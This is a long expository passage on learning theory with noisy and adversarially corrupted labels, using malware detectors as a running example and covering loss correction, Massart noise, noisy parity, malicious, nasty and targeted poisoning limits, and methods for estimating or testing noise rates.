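Most practical learners, including neural networks, minimize a loss, which is a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. They use a loss rather than the number of mistakes because smooth losses are easier to work with. When the two classes have different flip rates, the classifier with the lowest average loss on the observed labels can be the wrong one. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari, 2013) gives a way to correct for this when the learner knows both rates.

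Let η₊ be the probability that a malicious file gets the label "benign", and η₋ the probability that a benign file gets the label "malicious". For a given prediction, let L(malicious) and L(benign) be its loss under each label. The corrected loss is

- for the observed label "malicious": [(1 − η₋)L(malicious) − η₊L(benign)] / (1 − η₊ − η₋)
- for the observed label "benign": [(1 − η₊)L(benign) − η₋L(malicious)] / (1 − η₊ − η₋).

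Its average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. To check this, take the earlier case in which 18% of malicious files and 2% of benign files have the wrong label, and let a mistake cost 1. The detector predicts "malicious", so L(malicious) = 0 and L(benign) = 1. The corrected loss is −0.18/0.8 = −0.225 if the observed label is "malicious" and 0.82/0.8 = 1.025 if it is "benign". For a file that really is malicious, the average is

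0.82 × (−0.225) + 0.18 × 1.025 = 0,

which is right, because the prediction is correct. For a benign file, the average is 0.02 × (−0.225) + 0.98 × 1.025 = 1, the cost of a mistake.

The correction also works when one flip rate exceeds one half. In the earlier case with flip rates of 60% and 10%, where following the majority of labels fails, the corrected loss averages 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A team can also replace the 1s with its own penalties for misses and false alarms, which avoids the threshold errors that come from treating noisy labels as clean.

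The price is a more variable loss. Suppose that both flip rates equal η and the prediction is right. The corrected loss is then −η/(1 − 2η) when the label is right and (1 − η)/(1 − 2η) when it is wrong, and its variance is

η(1 − η) / (1 − 2η)².

This is 0.14 at η = 0.1, 6 at η = 0.4 and almost 25 at η = 0.45. Estimating the average loss for such files with the same precision therefore takes about 43 times as many examples at η = 0.4 as at η = 0.1. The squared factor multiplies the number of examples by 16, and the greater variability of the labels multiplies it by a further 2.7.

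Individual corrected losses can be negative, which is a problem for models that can memorize their training data. With the logarithmic loss that most neural networks use, such a model can push the corrected loss toward minus infinity by becoming more certain of memorized labels, without learning anything about new files. The correction is also only as accurate as the flip rates it uses, and estimating those is a separate problem.

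### When some examples are noisier than others

Random flips are equally likely for every file, but human and automatic labellers make more mistakes on some files than on others. Angluin and Laird gave an example of how this can mislead a learner. Adapted to malware, the example has two kinds of file, both malicious. Kind A makes up 10% of the data and has a wrong label 60% of the time. Kind B makes up 90% and has a wrong label 48% of the time. The true rule calls everything malicious and disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls kind A benign disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner chooses that rule, however many examples the learner has.

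Massart noise rules this out because it keeps every flip probability at or below a bound η_b that is less than one half, so enough data again reveal the true rule. In *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, Massart and Nédélec (2006) showed that, for large enough n, the classifier that best fits n examples has an expected disagreement with the observed labels that exceeds the lowest possible by about V / (n(1 − 2η_b)), up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved an almost matching lower bound. Each mistake on a clean label adds at least 1 − 2η_b to the expected disagreement, so the clean error is at most about V / (n(1 − 2η_b)²). Massart noise therefore requires roughly as much data as random flips at the rate η_b. *Noise in Classification* (2020) likewise gives the two models the same dependence on ε, but points out that this doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm.

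The two models differ in how fast a learner can run. Many fast learners use their examples only to estimate averages, such as the share of all files that are malicious and call a certain function. These learners are called statistical query algorithms. Random flips multiply the part of each average that depends on the labels by the same known factor, 1 − 2η, so a learner can correct for them. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, this makes arbitrarily high accuracy possible under random noise, whereas adversarial noise sets a minimum error. Under Massart noise the factor varies from file to file in an unknown way, so no single correction works.

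In 2019, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found the first fast algorithm for learning linear classifiers under Massart noise that makes no assumption about how the features are distributed. It looks for a linear rule that disagrees with at most about a fraction η_b of the labels among files far from the rule's boundary. It keeps that rule's answers for those files and repeats the search on the rest. The final classifier disagrees with at most η_b + ε of the observed labels. Goel and colleagues point out that this error rate can be much higher than the best achievable rate. This is because, at η_b = 0.4, the algorithm accepts a rule that disagrees with 40% of the labels in a region, whether those labels or the rule's answers are wrong.

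Suppose that 1% of files have flip probability 0.4 and the other 99% always have correct labels. The true rule then disagrees only with the 0.4% of labels that are wrong. But the bound η_b is 0.4, so the algorithm guarantees only that its classifier disagrees with at most a fraction 0.4 + ε of the labels. If 39% of the files are malicious, a detector that calls everything benign meets that guarantee. The algorithm may do much better on real data than the proof guarantees.

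Later results suggest that the gap applies to fast algorithms in general, not just this one. In 2022, Nasser and Tiegel proved that no fast statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below η_b, even when almost all examples have no noise. The same year, Diakonikolas, Kane, Manurangsi and Ren showed that, if a certain cryptographic problem is hard, a similar limit holds for all fast algorithms, up to a constant factor.

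These barriers no longer apply if the learner can assume more about the features. Goel and colleagues cite a fast algorithm that comes within ε of the best linear classifier when η_b is a fixed distance below one half and the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each feature follows an independent bell curve. The Gaussian assumption is hard to justify for malware detectors, whose features are often yes-or-no facts, such as whether a file calls a certain function, and are often strongly correlated.

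### Learning parity with noise

Angluin and Laird left open whether any reasonable kind of noise could make an easy learning problem infeasible. The leading candidate for such a problem is parity. Each example is a string of n bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1, and 0 otherwise.

With clean labels, each example gives a linear equation for the secret subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For n = 1,000, slightly more than 1,000 random examples are usually enough to determine the subset, and a computer can solve the equations in moments by adding them together to eliminate the unknowns.

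There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, but the Angluin–Laird bound for random label flips depends only on the logarithm of that number. Any two different subsets give different labels on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that picks a subset with clean error below one half on random inputs has found the secret. At η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 8,700 examples are enough to do this, and the difficulty is finding the subset that fits them best.

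Elimination fails because adding equations also adds their errors. A sum of k equations is correct with probability (1 + (1 − 2η)^k)/2, so at η = 0.1, a sum of 50 equations is correct with probability 0.500007. Gradual improvement also fails, because a guess that is wrong about a single bit gives the right label exactly half the time, the same as a random guess, and the learner can't tell that it is close. For the same reason, averages provide almost no information, and Diochnos notes that statistical query algorithms can't learn parities even without noise. The fastest known algorithms for the noisy problem take time almost exponential in n.

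Cryptographers use this difficulty to hide messages between two people who share the secret subset. To send one bit, the sender draws a random input, computes its parity label, flips the label with probability 0.1, adds the message bit, and sends the result with the input. The receiver computes the parity and subtracts it, which recovers the message bit with a 10% chance of error. Sending the bit 25 times with fresh random inputs and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error to less than one in a million. An eavesdropper who could extract the message bits could also tell noisy parity labels from coin flips, which researchers believe is about as hard as finding the secret. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. The 2022 cryptographic result on Massart noise relies on a closely related problem, learning with errors, which uses larger whole numbers instead of bits.

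### What the learner can certify

In the running example of 10,000 files, suppose the team knows that the labels flip independently at a rate of at most 10%, and that the true rule is one of its 10⁸ hypotheses. If the team finds the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training labels, then by the direct comparison its clean error is below 0.58%, with probability at least 99% over the random draw of the training sample and its labels. Like any PAC guarantee, this certificate limits only the average error over new files from the same distribution.

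The certificate becomes much weaker if the true rule is not among the hypotheses. Random flips still preserve the ranking, as Diochnos points out, so the learner can approach the best hypothesis it has. But the direct comparison requires one hypothesis to be right about every file, so the team must return to the Angluin–Laird calculation. With 10,000 files, that places the detector within about 8.6 percentage points of the best hypothesis, whose clean error is unknown. The team can't determine that error from the disagreement rate alone, because a lowest expected rate of 14% fits both a perfect rule with 14% noise and a rule with 5% clean error and 10% noise.

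Both calculations also require the flips to be independent of each other and of the files' contents. If an attacker chose the 1,000 wrong labels, neither the 0.58% figure nor the 8.6-point figure would be proven.

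## What error is unavoidable when an attacker corrupts the labels?

With enough data, a learner can eventually find the true rule when labels are flipped at random, but if an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, some error remains however many examples the learner collects. The proofs of these limits all use the same argument. If two different rules can produce the same data, the learner can't tell which one is true, so any answer it gives is wrong under at least one of them.

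An example with two kinds of file shows this. Most files are office documents, which everyone knows to be benign, and the rest are copies of one installer. The hypothesis class contains two rules, one that labels the installer malicious and one that labels it benign, and one of them is true. With clean labels, the learner could identify the true rule from a single copy of the installer.

### Malicious noise

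Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. In this model, an attacker replaces each example with probability β, choosing any file and any label. At β = 0.05, a sample of 10,000 contains about 9,500 genuine examples and 500 planted ones. Suppose the installer makes up 5.26% of all files, so that about 500 of the genuine examples are installers.

Whether the installer is malicious or benign, these 500 copies have the correct label, and the attacker plants 500 more with the wrong one. In both cases, the learner sees 9,000 documents and 1,000 installers, and half the installers are labelled "malicious" and half "benign". Whichever label the learner chooses for the installer, it is wrong in one of the two cases and misclassifies 5.26% of genuine files. A larger sample doesn't help, because the installers' labels still split evenly.

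In general, let ε be the installer's share of all files. Genuine installers make up (1 − β)ε of the sample and planted ones make up β. The two truths produce the same data when these are equal, which gives

β = ε / (1 + ε), or equivalently ε = β / (1 − β).

At β = 0.05, no learner that gives each file a fixed answer can guarantee an error below about 5.3%. Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that this limit holds for nearly every hypothesis class, regardless of how much data or computing time the learner has.

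If the same fraction of labels were flipped at random, about 500 of the roughly 526 copies of the installer in the sample would have the right label and 26 the wrong one. The majority label would become more reliable as the sample grew. Random flips make the right label impossible to determine only at a rate of one half. The attacker reaches that rate for the installer by using every allowed flip on copies of it.

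A learner can get as close to the 5.3% limit as its sample allows by choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples. The true rule disagrees only with planted examples, which make up at most a fraction β of a large sample. Counting only genuine examples, a rule with clean error e disagrees with about (1 − β)e of the sample. If that rule fits the data at least as well as the true rule, then (1 − β)e is at most β, so e is at most β / (1 − β).

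A learner needs many more examples as its target error approaches the limit. *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) proves that reaching error ε takes at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples, where Δ is the gap between ε/(1 + ε) and the corruption rate β. At β = 0.05, that is about 1,400 examples for a target error of 6% and about 35,000 for 5.4%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

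Learners that see only one class tolerate much less corruption. Suppose again that the rule is "malicious if the file has all of these features", with the features chosen from 30, and that the learner receives only malicious examples. There are 30 rare kinds of file, each missing a different feature. The true rule requires just one feature, so 29 of these kinds are malicious and one is benign. The attacker plants the benign kind, labelled "malicious", as often as each of the others appears. The learner then sees 30 equally common kinds and can't tell which one the attacker planted.

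Kearns and Li showed that when a learner sees examples with only one label, the corruption rate it can tolerate for this class is below ε/29, where ε is the target error. For a target error of 5%, that limit is 0.17%, compared with 4.8% when the learner sees both labels. They proved the same 0.17% limit for random label errors, so more data can remove the effect of random noise only if the learner has examples with both labels. Anomaly detectors that learn only from benign traffic therefore can't rely on more data to remove it.

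### When the attacker chooses the examples

The limit is higher under nasty noise, where the attacker chooses which examples to replace. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced this model, in which the number of replacements is random and averages a fraction β of the sample.

If the installer instead makes up 10% of all files, about 1,000 of the 10,000 examples are installers. The attacker changes the labels on 500 of them, to "benign" if the installer is malicious and to "malicious" if it is benign. Either way, the data contain 500 copies with each label, so the learner can't tell which label is correct, and a wrong answer misclassifies 10% of all files. In general, an attacker who can change a fraction β of the labels can hide the true label of a file that makes up 2β of the population.

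The factor of two comes from how many true labels each corruption offsets. Under malicious noise, the examples the attacker can replace are picked at random, and most are documents. Replacing one with a mislabeled installer adds one false label, which offsets one true label. Under nasty noise, the attacker can choose to corrupt the installers themselves. Each change then removes a true label and adds a false one, so the same 500 corruptions offset 1,000 true labels.

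A learner can get an error close to 2β by choosing, as before, the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels in the corrupted sample. The true rule disagrees with at most a fraction β of those labels, so the chosen hypothesis does too. Since the attacker changed at most a fraction β of the labels, the chosen hypothesis disagrees with at most 2β of the original ones.

This attack changes only labels, so the unavoidable error stays the same even if the attacker can't alter the files' features. It falls if the attacker can't choose which examples to mislabel. If 5% of the labels were selected at random and the attacker could flip only those, about 50 of the 1,000 installers would have wrong labels, and the majority label would be correct.

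A common safeguard also fails under nasty noise. With clean data, a team can train several detectors and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. A nasty attacker has seen those examples too and can corrupt them together with the training examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* gives a more elaborate procedure that still makes a learner more reliable, with a small increase in error.

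The same work shows that if an algorithm must work for every distribution of files, a fast learner for malicious noise can always be turned into a fast learner for nasty noise, with roughly the extra error that the two limits imply. But if the distribution is fixed and known, the difference between the two models can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a fast algorithm can learn some problems at a given rate of malicious noise, but no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on them with nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate.

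### Answering at random

The 5.3% and 10% limits assume that a detector always gives the same answer for the same file. If it labels each installer at random, with equal probability, it misjudges half of them on average, whichever labels are correct. In the malicious noise example, this lowers the error from 5.3% to 2.6%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can do better than half the original limit, and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a method that approaches this bound with a reasonable amount of data.

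Blanc showed that under nasty noise, the best achievable error is 1.5β when the learner doesn't know how the files are distributed and β when it does. At β = 0.05, these errors are 7.5% and 5%. The learner can estimate the distribution from a large enough sample of unlabelled files, provided that the attacker had no influence over the sample. Security teams often have many unlabelled files, but some of them may come from the attacker. If the attacker can only flip labels, a learner can approach 5% without the extra sample.

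The higher limits for fixed answers depend on one file being very common. If no single file makes up much of the population, a detector can toss a coin once for each file and keep the result, and Blanc proved that this gives about the same error as tossing again each time. Randomness lowers the average error in the worst case, but it gives someone who has to decide about the installer no information about whether it is malicious.

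### Competing with the best rule in the class

An agnostic learner only has to come within ε of opt, the lowest rate at which any hypothesis in its class disagrees with the observed labels. For a finite class, the Angluin–Laird bound at η = 0 still gives a sufficient sample size.

For infinite classes, the sample size again depends on the VC dimension, V. A class shatters a set of files if its rules can label the set in every possible way, and V is the size of the largest set it shatters. Rules of the form "malicious if larger than t" shatter any single file. They can't shatter two, because no such rule labels the smaller file malicious and the larger one benign, so V = 1. Straight-line boundaries in a plane can shatter three points that don't lie on one line, but never four, so V = 3. Linear classifiers with n features have V = n + 1.

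An agnostic learner needs on the order of V/ε² examples, or about 12,400 for a linear classifier with 30 features and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants. Finding a good rule from those examples is much harder. In 2006, Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami, and independently Guruswami and Raghavendra, proved that it is NP-hard to find a linear rule that agrees with 51% of the labels, even when some linear rule agrees with 99%. In that case, the examples would be enough to identify a rule that agrees with about 94% of the labels, but no known fast algorithm can guarantee a linear rule that agrees with much more than half.

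That result covers every possible distribution of files. Assuming a well-behaved distribution helps, as it does with Massart noise. Learning Theory Alliance's *Testing Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) credits such assumptions with many fast algorithms over the past 30 years. For example, Awasthi, Balcan and Long found a fast algorithm in 2014 for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. It tolerates malicious noise at a rate within a constant factor of the best possible.

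Even a learner with unlimited time may return a rule with high error on clean labels, because the agnostic guarantee applies only to error on the observed labels. Suppose the installer is malicious and the attacker flips 501 of its 1,000 labels. The true rule then disagrees with 501 observed labels and the false rule with only 499, so the learner returns the false rule. This rule meets the agnostic guarantee, since no hypothesis fits the observed labels better, but its clean error is 10%.

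The hypothesis class can also cause a large error without any attacker. Suppose a program is malicious if it has exactly one of two features, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear classifier can be right about at most three of the four, so opt is 25% even with perfect labels.

### Attacks on a single file

In a targeted attack, the attacker knows which file the detector will classify and chooses how to corrupt the training data based on that file. The learner isn't given this information. Its error is now the probability, over a random training sample and a random test file, that some corruption within the attacker's budget causes the detector to misclassify the file.

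Suppose ten kinds of file each make up 9% of the population, the hypothesis class shatters them, and everyone knows that the remaining files are benign. A sample of 10,000 contains about 900 copies of each kind, so an attacker who can change 500 labels can give one kind a false majority by flipping 451. An attacker without a target must choose that kind in advance, and a detector that follows the majority then misjudges 9% of files. A targeted attacker sees the file first and flips the labels of its kind, which makes all ten kinds vulnerable and raises the detector's error to 90% of files.

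A better detector can't avoid this error, because in a shattered set the learner can't infer the tenth kind's label from the labels of the other nine. If the attacker flips half of the target kind's labels, the learner sees an even split and can only guess. For some assignment of true labels to the ten kinds, the learner is therefore wrong on at least about 45% of files.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proved that this pattern is general. When the true rule belongs to the class, the best achievable error under targeted attack is proportional to Vβ, until it reaches a constant level. The lower bound uses files rare enough that the attacker can relabel every occurrence. The upper bound comes from splitting the training data into groups, training a detector on each and taking a majority vote.

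For example, with a million training files, 100 corruptions (β = 0.0001) and a class with V = 10, the method splits the files into 700 groups of about 1,429. The 100 corruptions can affect at most 100 groups, or one in seven. If fewer than a sixth of the detectors would have been wrong about a file without the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, and the vote is right. A detector trained on one clean group has an expected error of at most V/1,430, or 0.7%. By Markov's inequality, a sixth or more of the detectors would be wrong without the attack on at most six times that share of files, or 4.2%. In general, the bound is 42Vβ.

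Hanneke and colleagues give a lower bound of Vβ/32, capped at 1%. The two bounds differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and neither is useful at β = 0.05, where the upper bound exceeds 100% even for V = 1. They show how the error grows with V and β, but not how large it is. The voting method can also produce stability certificates for individual predictions.

A year earlier, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) showed in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that the error can still approach zero if the attacker's share of the data shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. They also tested several kinds of classifier on real data and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted attacks. They suggest that models that fit their training data closely are easier to mislead about a single example. Two standard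 techniques for limiting overfitting didn't help.

Targeted attacks do even more damage when the features don't determine the label. Suppose every training file is a copy of a remote-control program that is malicious half of the time. Among 10,000 copies, the number labelled "malicious" usually falls within 100 of 5,000. An attacker who knows the correct label of the next copy can nearly always push the majority to the wrong side by changing about 100 labels, or 1% of the data. This raises the error rate of a detector that predicts the majority label from 50% to nearly 100%. With a million copies, changing about 1,000 labels, or 0.1% of the data, is enough.

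Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has a similar weakness. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a randomised learner can limit the additional error to about √(Vβ), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do much better.

The square root comes from how quickly the learner's answer has to change. To do well without an attack, the learner must nearly always answer "benign" when the program is malicious slightly less than half of the time, and "malicious" when it is malicious slightly more than half of the time. If "slightly" means √β, the answer has to switch over a range about 2√β wide, so somewhere in that range, shifting the labels by β must change the probability of each answer by about √β. With V = 1 and β = 0.01, √(Vβ) is 10 percentage points before constants, compared with 1 point for Vβ.

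### The limits at a 5% corruption rate

The table assumes that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class and that the learner has unlimited data from both classes.

| Source of the errors | Lowest guaranteed clean error with fixed answers | Lowest guaranteed clean error with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious noise | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Label flips on examples the attacker chooses | 10% | 5% |
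| Nasty noise | 10% | 7.5%, or 5% if the learner knows the distribution of files |
| Targeted label flips, ten shattered kinds of file | At least about 45% | At least about 45% |

These are worst cases, and an actual attack may do much less harm. The limits also assume that the attacker's share stays at 5% as the dataset grows. An attacker who controls only 50 labels has a 0.5% share of 10,000 files but a 0.005% share of a million, so the 2β limit falls from 1% to 0.01%. More data lowers the limit if it comes from sources the attacker doesn't control. But if 5% of a mail service's users are dishonest, recruiting more users in the same proportions doesn't lower the limit.

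The learner can't always tell from its data which row applies, although it can test some assumptions about the noise.

The argument that two different true rules can produce the same data also limits what a learner can prove about a single prediction. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) showed in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that if two rules could each be the truth under some corruption within the budget, a learner can't certify its prediction as correct on any file where the rules disagree. In the nasty noise example, the learner could certify its answers for the documents but would have to abstain on every copy of the installer.

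## Can a learner find out how noisy its own labels are?

The certificates so far require someone to supply the noise rate η, an upper bound on it, or the attacker's budget. Without further assumptions, a team can't work out the required value from its labelled files, however many it has.

### Several noise rates can fit the same labels

Take a dataset where the observed probability of the label "malicious" runs from 0.2 for the most harmless-looking files to 0.8 for the most suspicious. Perhaps every label is right and all the files are ambiguous. Or perhaps the files at both ends are clear-cut and 20% of labels were flipped at random. With random flips, the observed probability is η + (1 − 2η)p(x), so each assumed η gives a clean label probability of

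p(x) = (observed probability − η) / (1 − 2η).

| Observed label probability | Clean probability if η = 0 | If η = 0.1 | If η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 1 |

All three readings predict the same observed labels, so more data of the same kind can't help a learner choose between them. But the right decision can depend on which reading is correct. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a file in the first row should trigger an alarm under the first two readings but not under the third.

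A noise rate η between 0.2 and one half doesn't fit the data. At η = 0.25, for example, the first row would need a clean probability of −0.1. The data therefore give an upper bound, since η can't exceed the smallest observed probability or one minus the largest. They give no lower bound above zero, because a noise rate of zero fits any dataset.

The Angluin–Laird calculation needs only an upper bound on η, so a team that knows the flips are random could use 0.2 there. Setting an alarm threshold requires η itself. The bound assumes that errors are random. If an attacker relabels every file in one malware family as benign, that family's observed probability is 0, the same as if the files were harmless.

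### Anchor points

When the flip rates differ between classes, researchers collect them in a transition matrix. Each row is a clean label, each column is an observed label, and each entry is the probability that a file with that clean label receives that observed label. For the earlier case in which 18% of malicious files and 2% of benign files are mislabelled, the matrix is

| Clean label | Labelled "malicious" | Labelled "benign" |
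|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Benign | 0.02 | 0.98 |

An anchor point is an example that certainly belongs to one class. Its observed labels give one row of the matrix. If analysts have confirmed that a ransomware family is malicious, and 180 of 1,000 samples are labeled "benign", the estimated flip rate for malicious files is 18%, with a 95% margin of about 2.4 percentage points. Benign anchors give the other row. With both rows, the team can correct the label probability of any other file. If the flip rate for benign files is 2%, a remote-control program with a 0.5 observed probability of being labeled malicious has a clean probability of (0.5 − 0.02) / (0.82 − 0.02) = 0.6.

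This works only if the flip rate is the same for all malicious files. If antivirus engines recognise ransomware more reliably than spyware, a rate measured on ransomware will be too low for spyware.

Often nobody has supplied any anchors. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains the usual substitute, which is to treat the file with the highest observed probability for each class as that class's anchor. The main objection is that the dataset may contain no true anchors. If the clean probabilities in the example run only from 0.1 to 0.9, the observed ones run from 0.10 to 0.74. The team would then estimate flip rates of 26% and 10% instead of 18% and 2%, and would conclude that a file with a 10% chance of being malicious is certainly benign.

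Neural networks tend to cause the opposite error. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, point out that a network trained on noisy labels often reports probabilities that are too extreme. If it gives 0.97 for an anchor whose observed probability is 0.82, the estimated flip rate is 3% instead of 18%.

### Doing without known anchors

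One approach needs anchors to exist but doesn't need to find them. Label noise can bring files' probabilities closer together but never pushes them apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a classifier and a transition matrix together, favouring the solution in which the clean probabilities differ most between files. They proved that, with enough data, this recovers the true matrix if every class has an anchor somewhere in the dataset. The method never estimates the observed probabilities separately, so it avoids the step where overconfidence does the most damage.

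Li and colleagues weaken the requirement further with a condition they call "sufficiently scattered". Suppose there are three malware families and six kinds of file, one for each way of assigning probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0% to the families. No file is an anchor, but the probabilities are spread widely enough to determine the matrix. With only two classes, the condition reduces to having an anchor for each, so it can help a team that sorts malware into families but not one that only separates malicious files from benign ones.

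For two classes, a learner can use a slightly weaker assumption. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, treat noisy data as two samples, one for each observed label, each contaminated with examples from the other class. Their motivating case comes from nuclear safeguards, where a detector must tell neutrons from gamma rays. The fission that produces neutrons also produces gamma rays, so even a laboratory can't collect a pure neutron sample, and about half of the examples labeled "neutron" may be gamma rays.

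One class is irreducible with respect to another if the first cannot be described as a mixture that contains some share of the second. If each class is irreducible with respect to the other, and the two contamination shares add up to less than one, the noisy data have a single explanation, which is the one with the most label noise that the data allow. Under this assumption, the upper bound is therefore the true value. No file has to be an anchor, but some files' label probabilities must come arbitrarily close to 0 and others' arbitrarily close to 1. For example, the assumption holds if a file's only feature is a score that follows a bell curve in each class, with equal widths and different centres, even though every score can occur in both classes.

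Irreducibility fails if the curves have different widths. Suppose benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The malicious curve is then at least 0.26 times as high as the benign curve at every score, so the malicious pile looks as if 26% of it could be benign. The method would estimate that 26% of the "malicious" labels are wrong, even with unlimited data and no labeling errors. Blanchard and colleagues proved that any method with a few natural properties, such as treating the classes symmetrically and working for every pair of distinct piles, must give the same explanation. This method is therefore a sensible default, but a team still has to judge whether irreducibility holds for its files.

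### Comparing several labels

A team can also estimate the noise from how often the labels of neighbouring examples agree. The method in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) assumes that each example has the same clean label as its two nearest neighbours, but it doesn't need to know that label. It also assumes that errors on neighbouring examples are independent, given the clean label.

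Suppose half of the files are malicious and the flip rates are again 18% and 2%. Then 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 42% of files are labelled "malicious". A file and its nearest neighbour are both labelled "malicious" with probability 0.5 × 0.82² + 0.5 × 0.02² = 33.6%. These two figures aren't enough to determine three unknowns, the share of malicious files and the two flip rates. The figures would be almost the same if 40% of files were malicious and both flip rates were about 9%. The second-nearest neighbour's label distinguishes the two cases, because all three labels are "malicious" 27.6% of the time in the first case and 30.2% in the second. Zhu, Song and Liu proved that such figures for single labels, pairs and triples identify the transition matrix. To rule out a solution with the two classes swapped, the learner also has to assume that labels are mostly right.

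The same equations work for three independent labels on one file, with no assumption about neighbours. According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), an earlier proof that at least three labels are needed assumes that each label is informative, which for two classes means that it depends on the clean label. The paper's own result drops that assumption and gives a less optimistic count of the labels needed, but it still requires the labels to be independent draws from the same distribution.

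Some services collect dozens of antivirus verdicts on a file, but these are unlikely to be independent when engines copy each other. If three engines all repeat one source, they agree on every file, and the equations give a noise rate of zero however often the source is wrong. The labels of neighbouring files can also be wrong together. Two variants of a program may evade detection for the same reason, and their matching wrong labels then look like evidence that the labels are right.

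Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Beyond Images*, used tabular and text data to test the neighbour method and two methods based on anchors or similar high-confidence examples. The average noise rate was about 30%. On most datasets, the estimated matrices had errors of around 0.1 or more. With two classes, an error of 0.1 means the flip rates are off by ten percentage points on average, and setting every entry to 0.5 without looking at the data would give an error of 0.2. The reported error on a standard image collection was about 0.05. Zhu, Wang and Liu attribute the larger errors to features that don't separate the classes well, which makes anchors rare and neighbours misleading. They improved the neighbour method by giving less weight to uninformative features. Malware features are often tabular too, and in the earlier example an error of one percentage point was enough to ruin the alarm threshold.

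### Testing the assumptions that matter

Instead of estimating the noise, a learner can check whether its data satisfy the assumptions behind its guarantee. In testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, an algorithm either rejects the dataset or accepts it and outputs a classifier. Goel and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to assumptions about label noise. Their algorithm has to meet two conditions:

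- Soundness: whatever distribution the examples come from, the probability that the algorithm accepts and outputs a classifier with error above opt + ε is at most δ.
- Completeness: if the data do satisfy the assumptions, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without completeness, an algorithm could meet the first condition by rejecting everything.

The learner can't test directly whether every file has the same flip probability, because it may never see the same file twice. The tester checks only what it needs to rule out a better classifier. In the simplest case, the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the classifiers are linear boundaries through the origin, and 20% of labels flip at random. An ordinary learning algorithm first proposes a candidate boundary. A rival boundary at an angle of 18 degrees to the candidate classifies 18/180, or 10%, of the files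 differently.

If the candidate is the true rule, 20% of the labels contradict it. Random flips don't depend on the features, so the contradicted files are spread in the same way as all the others. The candidate and its rival disagree on 10% of all files. Within that 10%, the labels support the rival on 2% of all files and the candidate on the other 8%, so switching to the rival would raise the error measured against the labels by 6 percentage points.

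The tester therefore checks that the candidate contradicts clearly fewer than half of the labels. It also checks, for every possible rival, that the region where the two boundaries disagree contains about the expected share of all files and about the same share of the files whose labels the candidate contradicts. If these conditions hold to within a small margin, no rival can be much better than the candidate, whatever process produced the labels.

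Checking each rival separately would take time exponential in the number of features. Goel and colleagues instead cut the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary. In each strip, they compare the average of every product of features, up to a fixed number of factors, with the value a Gaussian distribution would give. If these averages match in every strip, the shares are close to the expected ones for every rival at once. The proof places each rival's answers between two polynomials whose averages the tester has already checked.

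Under Massart noise, the contradicted files are no longer spread evenly, because some files have lower flip probabilities than others. But they are a subset of the files that random flips at the maximum rate could have produced. The tester therefore checks only that the contradicted files aren't too concentrated anywhere. If a dataset passes this test, it will still pass after files are removed.

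For any fixed maximum noise rate below one half, the whole procedure runs in polynomial time. When it accepts, its classifier is within ε of the best linear boundary on the dataset, even if the examples weren't independent. If it rejects, the team knows to try a slower agnostic learner, which makes no assumption about the noise.

Boundaries through the origin divide Gaussian data in half, which doesn't suit a problem where malware is rare. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) allows boundaries that don't pass through the origin. Its algorithm is slower when one class is very rare, though still much faster than exponential search. The paper also proves that the computation needed by statistical query algorithms must grow roughly as the number of features raised to a power proportional to 1/(1 − 2η_b)², where η_b is the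 maximum flip probability. Raising η_b from 0.4 to 0.45 quadruples that exponent. For malware detectors, the bigger obstacle is that a tester built for Gaussian features should reject yes-or-no features.

### Why noise at one half is easy to learn but hard to test

When every label flips with probability one half, the labels are coin tosses. Every classifier is wrong half of the time, so any output is optimal and learning is trivial. Testing is much harder, because completeness requires the tester to accept coin tosses, and soundness then requires its certificate to rule out any linear classifier that does noticeably better than chance.

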